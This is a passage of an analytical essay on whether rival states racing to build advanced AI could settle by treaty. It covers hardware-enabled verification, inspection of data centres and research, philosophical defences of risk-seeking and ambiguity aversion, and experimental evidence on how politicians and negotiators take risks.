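In *Part III* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips with an added processor that could prove how the chips had been used. They argue that near-real-time checks would leave a cheater little time to build a lead, because the other side could respond at once. The cheater would have to gain a decisive advantage within hours, which they consider implausible at present.

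Aarne and Petrie also consider chips that enforce the rules themselves. These would make it harder for a state to leave the agreement suddenly, but if one state secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, its rival's would remain locked. Each side could fear this at the same time, and the possibility alone might make such an agreement unacceptable.

A guaranteed minimum share would also reduce the fear of being cheated. If a state that loses its share still keeps a fraction m of the prize, two maxmin states in the even contest with known odds and costs of 0.1 can settle when

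s + 2m(1 − s) ≥ 0.8.

With nothing guaranteed, s must be at least 0.8. A guaranteed minimum of 0.2 lowers this to about 0.67. With a minimum of 0.4, each side is guaranteed at least what it expects from fighting, so any value of s is enough.

Nuclear weapons may already provide part of this minimum, because they would make even the weaker country dangerous to invade. The loser of a fight would also keep this protection, but that would not change the required s, because what the loser kept would come out of the winner's gains.

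Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could add limits on each side's total computing power, shared access to the leading models, or a right for each side to disable much of the other's AI hardware. A leading country would probably prefer to promise only that it would not undermine its rival's nuclear deterrent. But proving that it was keeping this promise could eventually require monitoring its whole research system, and if it broke the promise, the rival might by then be too weak to respond. Aarne and Petrie also propose that chips should always permit a baseline of computation, such as running approved models. This would do more to protect civilian services than to protect a state from a rival with far better AI.

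Simple guarantees may suit cautious states better than detailed ones. In *A Matter of Interpretation*, Grant, Kline and Quiggin (2011) model two parties who may disagree about whether a contract condition has been met. When the parties dislike ambiguity enough, a fixed payment on default is better for them than terms that share the risk more precisely. An AI treaty that adjusted each country's share based on test results would be open to the same disputes. A fixed minimum would be less flexible, but both sides would know what it meant.

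Review clauses limit how long a state is committed. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which the rules in the chips expire after a set time, for example three months, unless the participating governments renew them. Shorter commitments matter because small doubts add up. A state that fears up to a 3 per cent chance of being cheated each quarter has an s of 0.97 for the first quarter, but only 0.54 over five years. A review helps only if it gives the state a chance to leave while it is still strong enough to fight. If cheating would come without warning and be decisive, renewing a three-month agreement for five years would be as dangerous as signing a five-year one.

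### What inspectors could find

How far verification can raise s depends on what the agreement restricts. Large training runs in known data centres are the easiest to check. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspections are possible now, although they need many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Power meters could fill some of the gaps. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can catch, within a day, most training runs disguised as ordinary use of a model, and that hiding a run is expensive.

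Hidden data centres are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites and other methods can find most unconcealed sites with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. If a state tries to hide its chips, inspectors cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

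Tracking new chips would stop this hidden stock from growing, and tracking them is easier because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and their components. Inspectors would then have to find only the chips that already existed when the agreement began. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Restrictions on research would be the least secure. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster of that size. A secret discovery might still be of limited use, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, and testing them properly takes more chips. Inspectors could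 also check training runs in known data centres for unfamiliar methods, which would stop a secret project from using its discoveries there.

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective tools for detecting covert projects, and they need little new technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent forms of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. The other three rely on security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use. A state could probably get around the technical forms until researchers had made substantial progress. The human forms could give some assurance with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they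 would work, and that uncertainty is what troubles a maxmin state.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House volume that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspecting one would expose secrets about the other. A government might then fear the inspectors as well as its rival's cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore focus on methods that would confirm compliance without revealing models, data or code.

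Even a secure agreement could become less secure over time. As algorithms improve, a violation takes fewer chips, and smaller sites are harder to find. Scher adds that once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, a secret project will need fewer human experts, so fewer people could report it. Two cautious governments might therefore accept a limit on large training runs but reject a ban on research, and they might have to tighten inspections at each review to keep even that limit acceptable.

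## Whether it is rational to gamble on these grounds

Two governments can agree on every fact and still fight because they like gambles, see a settlement as a loss, or respond strongly to unknown odds. If one of these attitudes is a mistake, a good adviser might prevent the fight by explaining the mistake. But if it is a preference the government would keep after careful thought, explanation will not help, and someone has to change the terms on offer.

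Decision theorists judge rationality partly by consistency. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out axioms for preferences and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them acts as if maximising expected utility, with a single probability for each event. But consistency is a weak standard. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) point out that someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can ignore all the evidence without breaking any axiom. They argue that rational beliefs must also be justified.

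Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use a more practical test from Gilboa and Schmeidler. A choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains what it implies, without adding new information. People who judge "rain and wind tomorrow" more likely than "rain tomorrow" usually fail this test, because they see the error once someone points it out.

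### The compulsive gambler

Risk-seeking that comes from convex utility doesn't violate the axioms of expected utility theory. The axioms require preferences to be consistent, but they don't specify how much more a state should value the whole prize than half of it. A state that values half the prize at only a quarter of the whole can know the odds exactly, maximise its expected utility and still choose to fight rather than settle.

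Fearon's comparison of risk-seeking leaders with compulsive gamblers challenges this, but it depends on gambles recurring until one ruins the state. Fearon concludes only that such leaders are rare, and leaves open whether they would be irrational. A risk-neutral state, which he allows for, would also accept near-certain ruin if gambles recurred. It would stake everything it had on a 51 per cent chance of doubling it. If offered this gamble ten times in a row, it would accept every time, and its chance of surviving all ten would be about 0.1 per cent. So either risk neutrality is irrational too, or accepting near-certain ruin is not enough to show irrationality.

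Eventual ruin is also certain only if the prize has no limit, because a state that has won everything has nothing left to gamble for. If a state starts with an eighth of the prize and repeatedly stakes all it has at even odds, three wins in a row give it the whole prize. It has a one in eight chance of this, and otherwise it loses everything. A risk-seeking state could prefer that gamble to keeping its eighth.

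The argument from repetition does not apply to a single, decisive contest, but the loser also cannot recover, which gives even a gambler a reason to wait. Suppose a state with a utility exponent of 2 thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be 30 or 70 per cent, and fighting would reduce its utility by 0.1. Fighting now is worth 0.4. If it accepts an equal split until it learns which figure is right, it can fight at 70 per cent, which is worth 0.6, or keep the split at 30 per cent, which is worth 0.25. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.43. It loses this advantage over fighting now if the rival would attack on learning that it was the stronger side.

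A leader may still prefer to fight after considering all this and counting every future opportunity that defeat would take away. Critics can then object to the leader's values, but not to the reasoning.

### When the description changes the choice

Prospect theory is harder to defend as an account of rational choice. In an even contest with costs of 0.1, the theory's 1992 estimates imply that a government will accept an equal split if it measures gains and losses from having half the prize, but will fight if it measures them from having the whole prize. The same officials might therefore sign a treaty if a memo described it as "keeping half" but reject the same treaty if the memo described it as "giving up half".

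Most theorists call this an error because a rational choice should depend on the outcomes, and both memos describe the same outcomes. Officials who read the two memos side by side would presumably want to give the same answer to both. If so, they would not endorse their original choice on reflection.

Caring about losses is different from responding to a memo's wording. A government might decide, after reading both memos, that closing a working data centre is worse than never building it, because people have organised their lives around it. The harm to those people is then part of the outcome under either wording. Such a government can satisfy Savage's axioms by treating "half the prize after holding 80 per cent" and "half the prize after holding 20 per cent" as different outcomes.

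This defence needs a limit, because no choice would ever be inconsistent if every new description created a new outcome. It works best when the reference point is something people actually had. If a government is disappointed to get half of a prize it had only hoped to win, that is a poor justification for a war.

Critics also need a standard for calling a risk excessive, which is hard to find when a decision involves several goals with no common scale. O'Neill suspects that analysts judge by results instead. They are likely to study Kennedy's failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs as an example of risk-taking, but not his successful blockade of Cuba. Yet a gamble that fails may have been sensible when the leader chose it.

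### Buchak's defence of weighting chances

Probability weighting looks like another mistake, since a person who knows that a chance is 50 per cent acts as if it were something else. But the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a similar kind of weighting as rational. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) summarises her theory, in which people have an attitude to risk that is separate from their utilities and probabilities.

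To value a gamble, a person ranks its outcomes from worst to best, starts with the utility of the worst, and adds each further gain multiplied by a weight. With three outcomes, the *risk-weighted expected utility* is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂),

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of doing at least as well as the second and third outcomes, and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility.

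Buchak's example is a choice between a stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up guarantees a utility of at least 1, with an 80 per cent chance of at least 4, a 30 per cent chance of at least 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the stable job's. It is worth only 3.10 to a cautious person with r(p) = p², and 4.88 to a risk-inclined person with r(p) = √p.

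A state with the second risk function would value an even chance of the whole prize at 0.71, so it would fight rather than accept half, even if fighting itself lost it 0.1. It would do this although it knows the odds and thinks half the prize is exactly half as good as the whole. Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities do not settle how much weight to give to the better and worse possibilities. On her view, everyone has to decide this before choosing, and weighting each gain by its probability is only one permissible way to do it. The argument seems to apply especially well to a single contest, because nobody will receive the average result.

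The theory violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*. According to this principle, if two options have the same result whenever a certain event occurs, that result should not affect the choice between them. In a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) illustrates the conflict with the Allais paradox. Many people prefer an acceptable prize for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of that prize, a 10 per cent chance of a better one and a 1 per cent chance of a bad one. If the 89 per cent chance brings the bad prize under both options instead, many of the same people choose the option with the chance of the better prize, even though only the shared result has changed. Buchak regards such preferences as reasonable and rejects the principle.

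Another objection is that risk-inclined people will accept a sure loss. Someone with r(p) = √p would pay 0.6 for a ticket that wins 1 if a fair coin lands heads, and the same for a ticket on tails. The two tickets together cost 1.2 and always pay 1. Buchak replies that the value of a bet depends on what the person already holds. Once someone holds the heads ticket, the tails ticket only turns a gamble into a certainty, so it is worth just 0.29 to them and they will not pay 0.6 for it.

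This reply defends one state's choice to gamble, but not the combined choices of two such states that fight each other. One in effect bets on heads and the other on tails. Neither is inconsistent, but together they use up resources on a contest that cannot produce more than the prize they already had.

Other critics accept that expected utility is too restrictive but reject Buchak's alternative. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) defends the *Betweenness* axiom, under which someone who is indifferent between two options should value a coin toss between them the same as either one. A state with r(p) = √p violates this axiom. Suppose a treaty gives it 71 per cent of the prize and a costless fight gives it an even chance of everything. Each is worth 0.71 to the state, but a coin toss between them is worth 0.76. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) object in *What is risk aversion?* that a separate risk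 function makes attitudes to risk look wholly distinct from what people desire.

### The case for planning for the worst

Ellsberg's choices also break the sure-thing principle, so anyone who defends maxmin has to explain why a rational person would give up that principle. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that keeping it can be worse, because without enough evidence any single probability is arbitrary, and so is a serious decision that depends on it. In that case, they argue, a rational person should admit ignorance instead of inventing a figure.

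In one example, Gilboa and colleagues describe an American administration deciding whether to attack a country that may be developing nuclear weapons, when experts disagree about whether the country will have a working weapon within a year. If a probability of 90 per cent would justify an attack and 20 per cent would not, they think it would be irrational for the administration to pick 90 per cent and act as if it were known. The administration could instead default to peace unless it has good reasons for war, or judge each option by its worst case. They grant that neither method is perfectly rational, and that there may be no perfectly rational choice.

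The argument against false precision is convincing, but it does not always favour peace. The worst result of not attacking might be a hostile nuclear power. A default can also favour either side in the AI case, because governments could see the race, rather than an agreement, as the status quo.

Admitting ignorance does not lead directly to maxmin either. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) argues that the rational response is to look for a *robust* choice, one that does not rest on arbitrarily favouring some reasonable probabilities over others. He illustrates this with Pascal's wager, in which a person considers a religious life because a god might exist and reward believers. If many rival gods are equally possible and each punishes followers of the others, a person who bets on one is acting on hope, with no more evidence for that god than for the rest. In Nehring's example,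 choosing a faith at random is worse than living without one if there are more than 20 to choose from.

The same reasoning counts against optimism about unknown odds. Suppose the evidence puts each state's chance of winning between 30 and 70 per cent and favours neither side. Someone who backed one side at random would win half the time. After subtracting 0.1 for losses from fighting, this would be worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 from an equal split. A government that fights because its chance might be 70 per cent has no better evidence for that figure than for 30 per cent.

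A government with excellent engineers should already have included their skill in its estimate of the odds, so counting it again to defend such optimism would be a mistake. Xia cites experiments by Heath and Tversky in which people sought ambiguity when they considered themselves knowledgeable, and the government might likewise prefer to rely on its engineers.

Nehring treats ambiguity aversion as only a "semi-rational" response. His own proposal also has a drawback, because whether a choice is robust can depend on which other options are available, as with minimax regret.

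### Changed plans and unwanted information

The most serious objection to maxmin concerns decisions that unfold over time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein raised it in *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), with an example that uses Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow.

A cautious player can win $100 by betting on a ball's color, and plans to bet on "black or yellow", which has a known two in three chance, rather than on "red or yellow". Before betting, the player hears that the ball is not yellow. The chance of red is now at least one in three, but the chance of black could be zero, so the player switches to red. Either bet would have won if the ball had been yellow, so switching turns the plan into a bet on "red or yellow", which was worth only $33 in the worst case, compared with $67 for the original plan. A player who foresees this would pay up to $33 not to hear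 whether the ball is yellow.

A cautious government might sign a treaty before reading an intelligence assessment because it expects the assessment would change its mind. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) gives a similar example from game theory, in which a player would commit to one strategy in advance but prefer another when it is time to move. A government's announced strategy may therefore not reliably predict what it will do.

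The player could resolve to stick to the plan, but then money already spent can affect the choice. Suppose a yellow ball wins only if the player first pays $30. A cautious player who pays will plan to bet on black, and one who does not pay will plan to bet on red. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow, both face the same bets, and the one who paid cannot recover the $30. Yet if they stick to their plans, they will choose differently. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as an elementary error, and a government that continued a war because of what it had already spent would make a similar one.

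Another solution is to enlarge the set of probabilities until the plan and the later choice agree. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) shows that this may increase the ambiguity a person perceives. To be consistent in the urn example, the player would have to disregard the known one in three chance of red and treat it as anything from one in nine to certainty.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that people who are sensitive to ambiguity must give up at least one of three things: complete freedom in their attitude to ambiguity, always keeping to their plans, and always basing decisions only on what can still happen. In his view, the player who pays to avoid information still values it, but values the ability to keep to the plan more. If the player could make a binding commitment, the information would do no harm. He accepts the test of reflection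 but denies that everyone who takes it must feel embarrassed.

Hill (2020) argues in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that the conflict disappears if we compare plans only over the contingencies the decision-maker envisages. People then refuse information only when accepting it would compromise other information they had expected to receive.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer the argument about commitment by distinguishing ambiguity aversion from addiction. A smoker who throws away cigarettes is fighting a physical urge, whereas a cautious player could think about the odds differently. This is a good reply for one person gambling alone. It is weaker for a government, which cannot reason away the different views its successors may hold, and which signs treaties partly to bind those successors.

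Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's choices also supports the cautious government. They suggest that people dislike unknown odds because, in ordinary life, an opponent may be able to manipulate them, and that people are mistaken to apply the same rule to an urn that nobody can tamper with. A rival state can hide its strength, cheat or choose when to fight, so caution towards it may be good strategy, although a government could reach the same conclusion with ordinary probabilities. In a later *Rejoinder* (2009), they grant that the standard approach does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

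### Whose attitude counts

These defences are most persuasive for people who gamble with what is theirs. A government gambles with other people's lives and property, and its leader's consistent preferences do not give it permission to do so. Suppose a leader has a utility exponent of 2 and the citizens have an exponent of 1/2. In an even contest with costs of 0.1, an equal split is worth 0.25 to the leader and 0.71 to the citizens, while fighting is worth 0.4 to both. The leader would fight even without any private incentive to stay in office, but the decision would be bad by the citizens' own values.

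Fearon sets aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while the population pays, and he acknowledges that his subject is really war between "unitary" actors. A state may not have a single attitude at all. Imagine three equally powerful factions choosing between a race, a treaty and a pause without a treaty:

- One prefers the race, then the treaty, then the pause.
- One prefers the treaty, then the pause, then the race.
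- One distrusts treaties, and prefers the pause, then the race, then the treaty.

If majorities in a state prefer racing to build advanced AI over a treaty, a treaty over a pause, and a pause over racing, the state's preferences are circular even though each faction's are consistent. Its decision may then depend on the order of the votes. No utility function can represent circular preferences, so the state is neither risk-seeking nor risk-averse.

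Other governments reach decisions in a more stable way. Xia interprets the rule that mixes the best and worst cases as a contest between a hopeful self and a cautious self within one person. In a government, different officials could play these two roles, and the weight on the worst case would reflect how much influence the cautious ones had. An election or a new minister could then shift that weight even if no individual's views changed.

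Public officials also have to explain their decisions. Gilboa and colleagues describe a health official who must decide on a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with unknown probabilities. The official will have to face bereaved parents, and could hardly tell them that the decision rested on an arbitrary probability. A leader who gambled on a war and lost would also struggle to justify the choice by saying that half the prize had seemed dull. It would be easier to defend the gamble by showing that citizens would have rejected the settlement, or that it would have left them in danger.

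| Attitude | Axiom or principle at issue | Best defence | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking (convex utility) | None | The axioms do not dictate how much half the prize is worth | Citizens who do not share the taste bear the loss |
| Choosing by reference point (prospect theory) | The same outcomes should lead to the same choice | Losing something people already have can do real harm | A new description alone can change the choice |
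| Risk-weighting (Buchak) | Sure-thing principle; Betweenness | Probabilities alone do not settle how much the best and worst cases should count | Shared results, which should be irrelevant, can reverse a preference |
| Maxmin | Sure-thing principle | The evidence may not justify a single probability | It can lead people to abandon plans or refuse useful information |
| Ambiguity-seeking | Sure-thing principle | People may reasonably trust their own competence | The evidence supports the hopeful probability no better than the others |

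## How leaders and negotiators take risks in practice

Fearon thought that risk-seeking leaders were rare but offered no data. Researchers have since run bargaining games with students, given choice problems to politicians and climate negotiators, and tried to infer states' attitudes to risk from their behaviour. Few of the people tested liked gambling in every situation, but many gambled when they were behind or when the safe option looked like a loss.

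### Students who could fight

In *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019) had 316 students in Jena bargain in pairs over 200 units of money, each worth seven euro cents. If a pair failed to agree, one student kept all 200 units and the other, the underdog, got 10. The underdog could accept this or escalate, which cost both students money but gave the underdog a chance of a larger payment. Even an underdog who won ended up with less than the other student.

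Escalating led to a gamble for half of the pairs. In the other pairs, it gave each student the gamble's average result for certain.

| Underdog's chance of winning, and cost to each side | Underdog's average payoff from escalating | Escalated when the result was a gamble | Escalated when it was certain | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, cost 10 | 56 | 89% | 83% | 53% |
| 70%, cost 58 | 8 | 73% | 48% | 37% |
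| 10%, cost 10 | 8 | 64% | 48% | 49% |

In the last two versions, an underdog who cared only about the average payoff would have kept the 10 units, but most escalated when the result was a gamble. These students escalated more often when the result was a gamble than when it was certain, whereas risk-averse underdogs would have done so less often.

Miettinen and colleagues explain this by assuming that underdogs take the other student's payoff as their reference point. If the underdog gets P and the rival gets D, the underdog's utility is

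P − λ(D − P)^γ,

where λ measures how much the underdog dislikes being behind. If γ is below 1, each further unit of disadvantage hurts less than the one before. With a cost of 58, the certain result leaves the underdog 78 units behind. The gamble leaves a gap of 30 units with a 70 per cent chance and 190 with a 30 per cent chance, which also averages 78. But if γ is 0.5, the certain gap feels like 8.8 and the gamble like 8.0, so the underdog prefers the gamble. A country that was behind in AI and compared itself with the leader might reason in the same way.

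The amounts were tiny, however. In the last two versions, escalating cost the underdog an average of 2 units, or 14 cents, which may be why almost half escalated even when the result was certain. A wish to hurt the rival does not explain their choices well, because 48 per cent escalated in both versions when the result was certain, although doing so took 114 units from the rival in one and only 18 in the other. Underdogs escalated more often when the result was a gamble, which is better evidence of risk-seeking. This effect was clearest when fighting was expensive. It was weaker when the chance of winning was only 10 per cent, and in that case it was no longer statistically significant once the students had gained experience.

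The bargaining results support Fearon's emphasis on costs. Pairs agreed most often when escalation was most expensive, mainly because the students in the stronger position asked for less. Making the result of escalation a gamble did not change how often pairs agreed.

Students were more cautious in a game that Clarke and Sopher (2017) describe in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*. In each round, pairs drawn from 107 students at Rutgers University divided their money between a joint fund and their own defences, then bargained over the fund. If they could not agree, a random draw gave all of it to one of them, and spending more on defence improved a student's chance of winning.

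Risk-neutral players would always have ended up in the draw, but 40 per cent of rounds ended without one. The prediction follows from the rules, because the draw destroyed nothing, so agreeing saved nothing, and players could demand only whole units. With a fund of 5 units and even odds, avoiding the draw would have required one player to accept 2 units instead of a gamble worth 2.5. Even a slight dislike of risk would have made that acceptable.

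Clarke and Sopher could not tell whether the students compromised because they disliked risk or because they were generous. Students who made safer choices in a separate lottery test did not compromise more often. The contrast with the Jena students fits prospect theory, since the Rutgers students were still dividing a gain while the Jena underdogs had already fallen behind. But the two games differ in too many other ways to establish that prospect theory explains the contrast.

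### Members of parliament

Politicians also respond to whether a choice looks like a gain or a loss. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel a well-known problem about a disease outbreak. In its standard version, the outbreak will kill 600 people unless officials act. Participants choose between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and one that has a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. A second group sees the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so the first means that 400 people will die.

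*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives results for 154 members of parliament and 1,557 citizens. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 41 per cent of the politicians and 36 per cent of the citizens chose the gamble. When they were described as deaths, these figures rose to 80 and 71 per cent. The politicians gambled somewhat more often overall, but the sample is too small to be sure that the two groups differ.

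As a rough illustration, if two leaders chose independently at these rates, both would gamble 17 per cent of the time when they saw gains and 64 per cent of the time when they saw losses. Whether a leader sees a settlement as a gain or a loss could therefore matter more than whether politicians as a group like risk.

One objection to such experiments is that their descriptions are incomplete, so someone who reads that a programme saves 200 people may assume that it could save more. In a replication, DeKay (2026) reports that framing effects in risky choice persist when the option descriptions are matched and complete.

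The outbreak problem still does not show how strongly politicians prefer a gamble, because both programmes save the same number of people on average and even a slight preference decides the choice. In an even contest with costs of 0.1, a state will reject an equal split only if it prefers a 40 per cent chance of the whole prize to a certain half. Some of the 80 per cent who chose the gamble in the outbreak problem might not have accepted one on those terms.

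Sheffer and colleagues also tested whether politicians would keep spending on a disappointing programme. In the scenario, a government had invested $500 million in business loans and recovered less than it expected, and officials wanted another $100 million. Of 382 members of parliament, 84 per cent voted to continue, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret the difference as a stronger tendency among politicians to escalate a commitment because of money already spent. But the officials projected that the extension would recover the whole shortfall as well as the new money, so voting for it was not clearly a mistake. A larger past loss also did not make the politicians more willing to continue, as 81 per cent voted for the extension when the shortfall was $200 million and 86 per cent when it was $50 million.

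Other studies find that politicians depart from expected utility less than other people do. Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested Dutch members of parliament, partly with real money. The politicians deviated in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians were less cautious than students about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses. *In a League of Their Own*, however, finds little difference between Dutch local politicians and students.

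Linde and Vis also found that votes influenced politicians' reference points more than policy did. A leader might therefore see an AI agreement as a loss because it would be unpopular, even if it left the country better off than before.

The evidence on public accountability is mixed. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) tested 440 local politicians in the United States. Reminding them that they would have to answer for their decisions made one subgroup take more risks. A similar reminder had no clear effect on the members of parliament who faced the outbreak problem.

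Politicians may also differ from the public because of who chooses to enter politics. Heß, von Scheve and colleagues (2013), in *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population*, surveyed members of the Bundestag in late 2011. The members were far more risk-loving than the average German, and also more risk-loving than the self-employed. But someone who enjoys the risks of a political career may not want to gamble with the country's security.

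Loss aversion seems to vary more than the standard estimates suggest. In *Loss Attitudes in the US Population*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues tested a representative sample of 2,000 Americans and found that about half were *loss tolerant*, meaning they weighed losses less than gains. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may be why experiments on students found so much of it.

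This weakens the hope that loss aversion will make satisfied states peaceful. Suppose a state holds half the prize and faces an even contest with costs of 0.1. On Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, it will accept as little as 35 per cent to avoid a fight. If its leader weighted gains and losses equally, it would accept no less than 41 per cent. If the leader gave losses only half as much weight as gains, it would fight rather than keep its half.

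### Climate negotiators and unknown odds

Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested 80 people from 49 countries at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. Forty-three were negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups or universities. Each could bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held 100 balls in an unknown mix. A correct bet was worth €50, though only one participant in 50 would play for real money.

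Of the 80 participants in the Paris group, 57.5 per cent preferred the urn with known odds, 27.5 per cent were indifferent and 15 per cent preferred the urn with unknown odds. Among 189 Italian university students who faced the same choice, 70 per cent preferred known odds and 9 per cent preferred unknown ones. If these attitudes carried over to AI, unclear odds would give most pairs of negotiators a reason to settle. Two leaders drawn at random from the Paris group would both prefer unknown odds only about 2 per cent of the time.

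For a third urn, two equally good experts disagreed, as intelligence agencies sometimes do. One said all the balls were red, and the other said they were all black. About half of the policymakers preferred the urn with known odds to this one, but 20 per cent preferred the urn the experts disagreed about.

Berger and Bosetti also checked whether people disliked unknown odds because they found the calculation difficult. For another urn, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black, which again gives even odds. Of the 58 policymakers who either liked or disliked unknown odds, 24 treated this urn as equal to the one with 50 balls of each colour. Those 24 could do the calculation, so their attitude to unknown odds was probably a real preference.

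Experiments in which people bet on draws from an urn have no rival, whereas negotiations do. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite an experiment that used games between players to classify people's attitudes, and found that 32 per cent liked ambiguity and only 22 per cent disliked it. In their own experiment, ambiguity had no effect on how much Spaniards paid to protect their group's savings. They suggest that many people form only a vague impression of a probability even when they are told the exact figure. A government might likewise treat a precise estimate of its chances as a guess.

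People commonly avoid unknown odds when a gain is fairly likely, but seek them when a gain is unlikely or when they face a loss. Berger and Bosetti tested only gains at roughly even odds, so their results may not apply to a government that thinks it is losing.

Suppose A is behind B, and both think A has between a 5 and a 25 per cent chance of winning a fight in which each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value. If A gives its worst case a weight of only 0.25, it acts as if its chance were 20 per cent and demands at least a tenth of the prize. If B gives its own worst case a weight of 0.75, it also acts as if A's chance were 20 per cent and will concede up to 30 per cent of the prize. They can still settle, and A's optimism gets it better terms.

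The danger is greater if B also sees any concession as a loss. B might then seek unknown odds too, act as if A's chance were only 10 per cent, and concede at most 20 per cent of the prize. They could still settle on any share for A between 10 and 20 per cent. But if each side lost only 1 per cent of the prize's value by fighting, A would demand at least 19 per cent, B would concede at most 11, and they would fight. A country that is behind in AI may hope that the odds stay unclear, even though clearer odds would make a settlement easier.

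### From a few euros to a war

We can learn little from small-stakes experiments about how much a government would value half of a very large prize compared with the whole. Clarke and Sopher cite an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin that expected utility theory cannot explain much caution over small stakes. If someone's utility curved enough to make them turn down good bets worth a few dollars, it would also make them absurdly cautious about large sums. The students in Clarke and Sopher's experiment earned a median of about $14 in total. If they were cautious about such amounts, the cause was probably something other than the curvature of their utility, such as loss aversion. The experiment cannot show what exponent they would have in a contest over a whole country's future.

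Framing effects are more likely to carry over to real decisions, because they depend on a comparison with a starting point and appear in both lottery bets and public health problems. Their size in a real crisis is unknown. A member of parliament choosing a programme in a questionnaire puts no lives at risk, while a government deciding on war has advisers, time to argue and far more information. Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that evidence linking urn experiments to behaviour outside the laboratory is relatively scarce, although some studies have found such a link.

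Higher stakes do not necessarily make people more careful. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) discusses *psychic numbing*, in which people respond less strongly to suffering as its scale grows. Combined with loyalty to one's own group, numbing can make killing hundreds of thousands of enemy civilians feel less important than losing far fewer of one's own troops. It could also encourage people to risk a larger loss for a chance to avoid a certain one, because each additional death feels less bad than the last. The curved value function in prospect theory describes the same pattern for losses in general.

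The same work describes how a clearly inferior option can make another look attractive. An official who lists an all-out attack on a rival's data centres among the choices might make sabotage seem moderate, even if nobody intends to attack.

Overconfidence can also look like a taste for risk. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on a study of about 2,000 national security officials. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 58 per cent of the time. Ninety-six per cent of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain in every judgement.

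Suppose a risk-neutral government values a prize at 1 and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of winning it by fighting, with losses of 0.1 whether it wins or not. It expects 0.8 from fighting, so it turns down an offer of 70 per cent of the prize. If its real chance of winning is 58 per cent, fighting is worth only 0.48. An observer who knew the real chance, and assumed the government knew it too, would conclude that the government was strongly risk-seeking, with an exponent of about 2.

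### Inferring attitudes from alliances

Another approach is to look at what states have done. Bueno de Mesquita inferred a state's attitude to risk from its alliances, comparing the security they gave it with the security it would have had under the safest and most dangerous sets of alliances available. He counted a state as risk-seeking if it accepted more danger than it needed to. Morrow also tried to infer risk attitudes from alliances.

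Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, applied Bueno de Mesquita's measure to countries involved in Europe from 1816 to 1992. Democracies were more risk-averse than other states, whatever their strategic situation. States moving from autocracy to democracy took more risks than states with a stable form of government.

However, alliances are an uncertain guide to attitudes toward risk. A state may have few allies because no other state wants to ally with it, or because it is safe without them. The United States avoided formal alliances for most of the nineteenth century, but two oceans protected it, so this is little evidence that it was risk-seeking. A cautious choice of allies can also reflect how easily voters could remove the leader, as in Goemans and Fey's model, rather than anyone's attitude toward risk.

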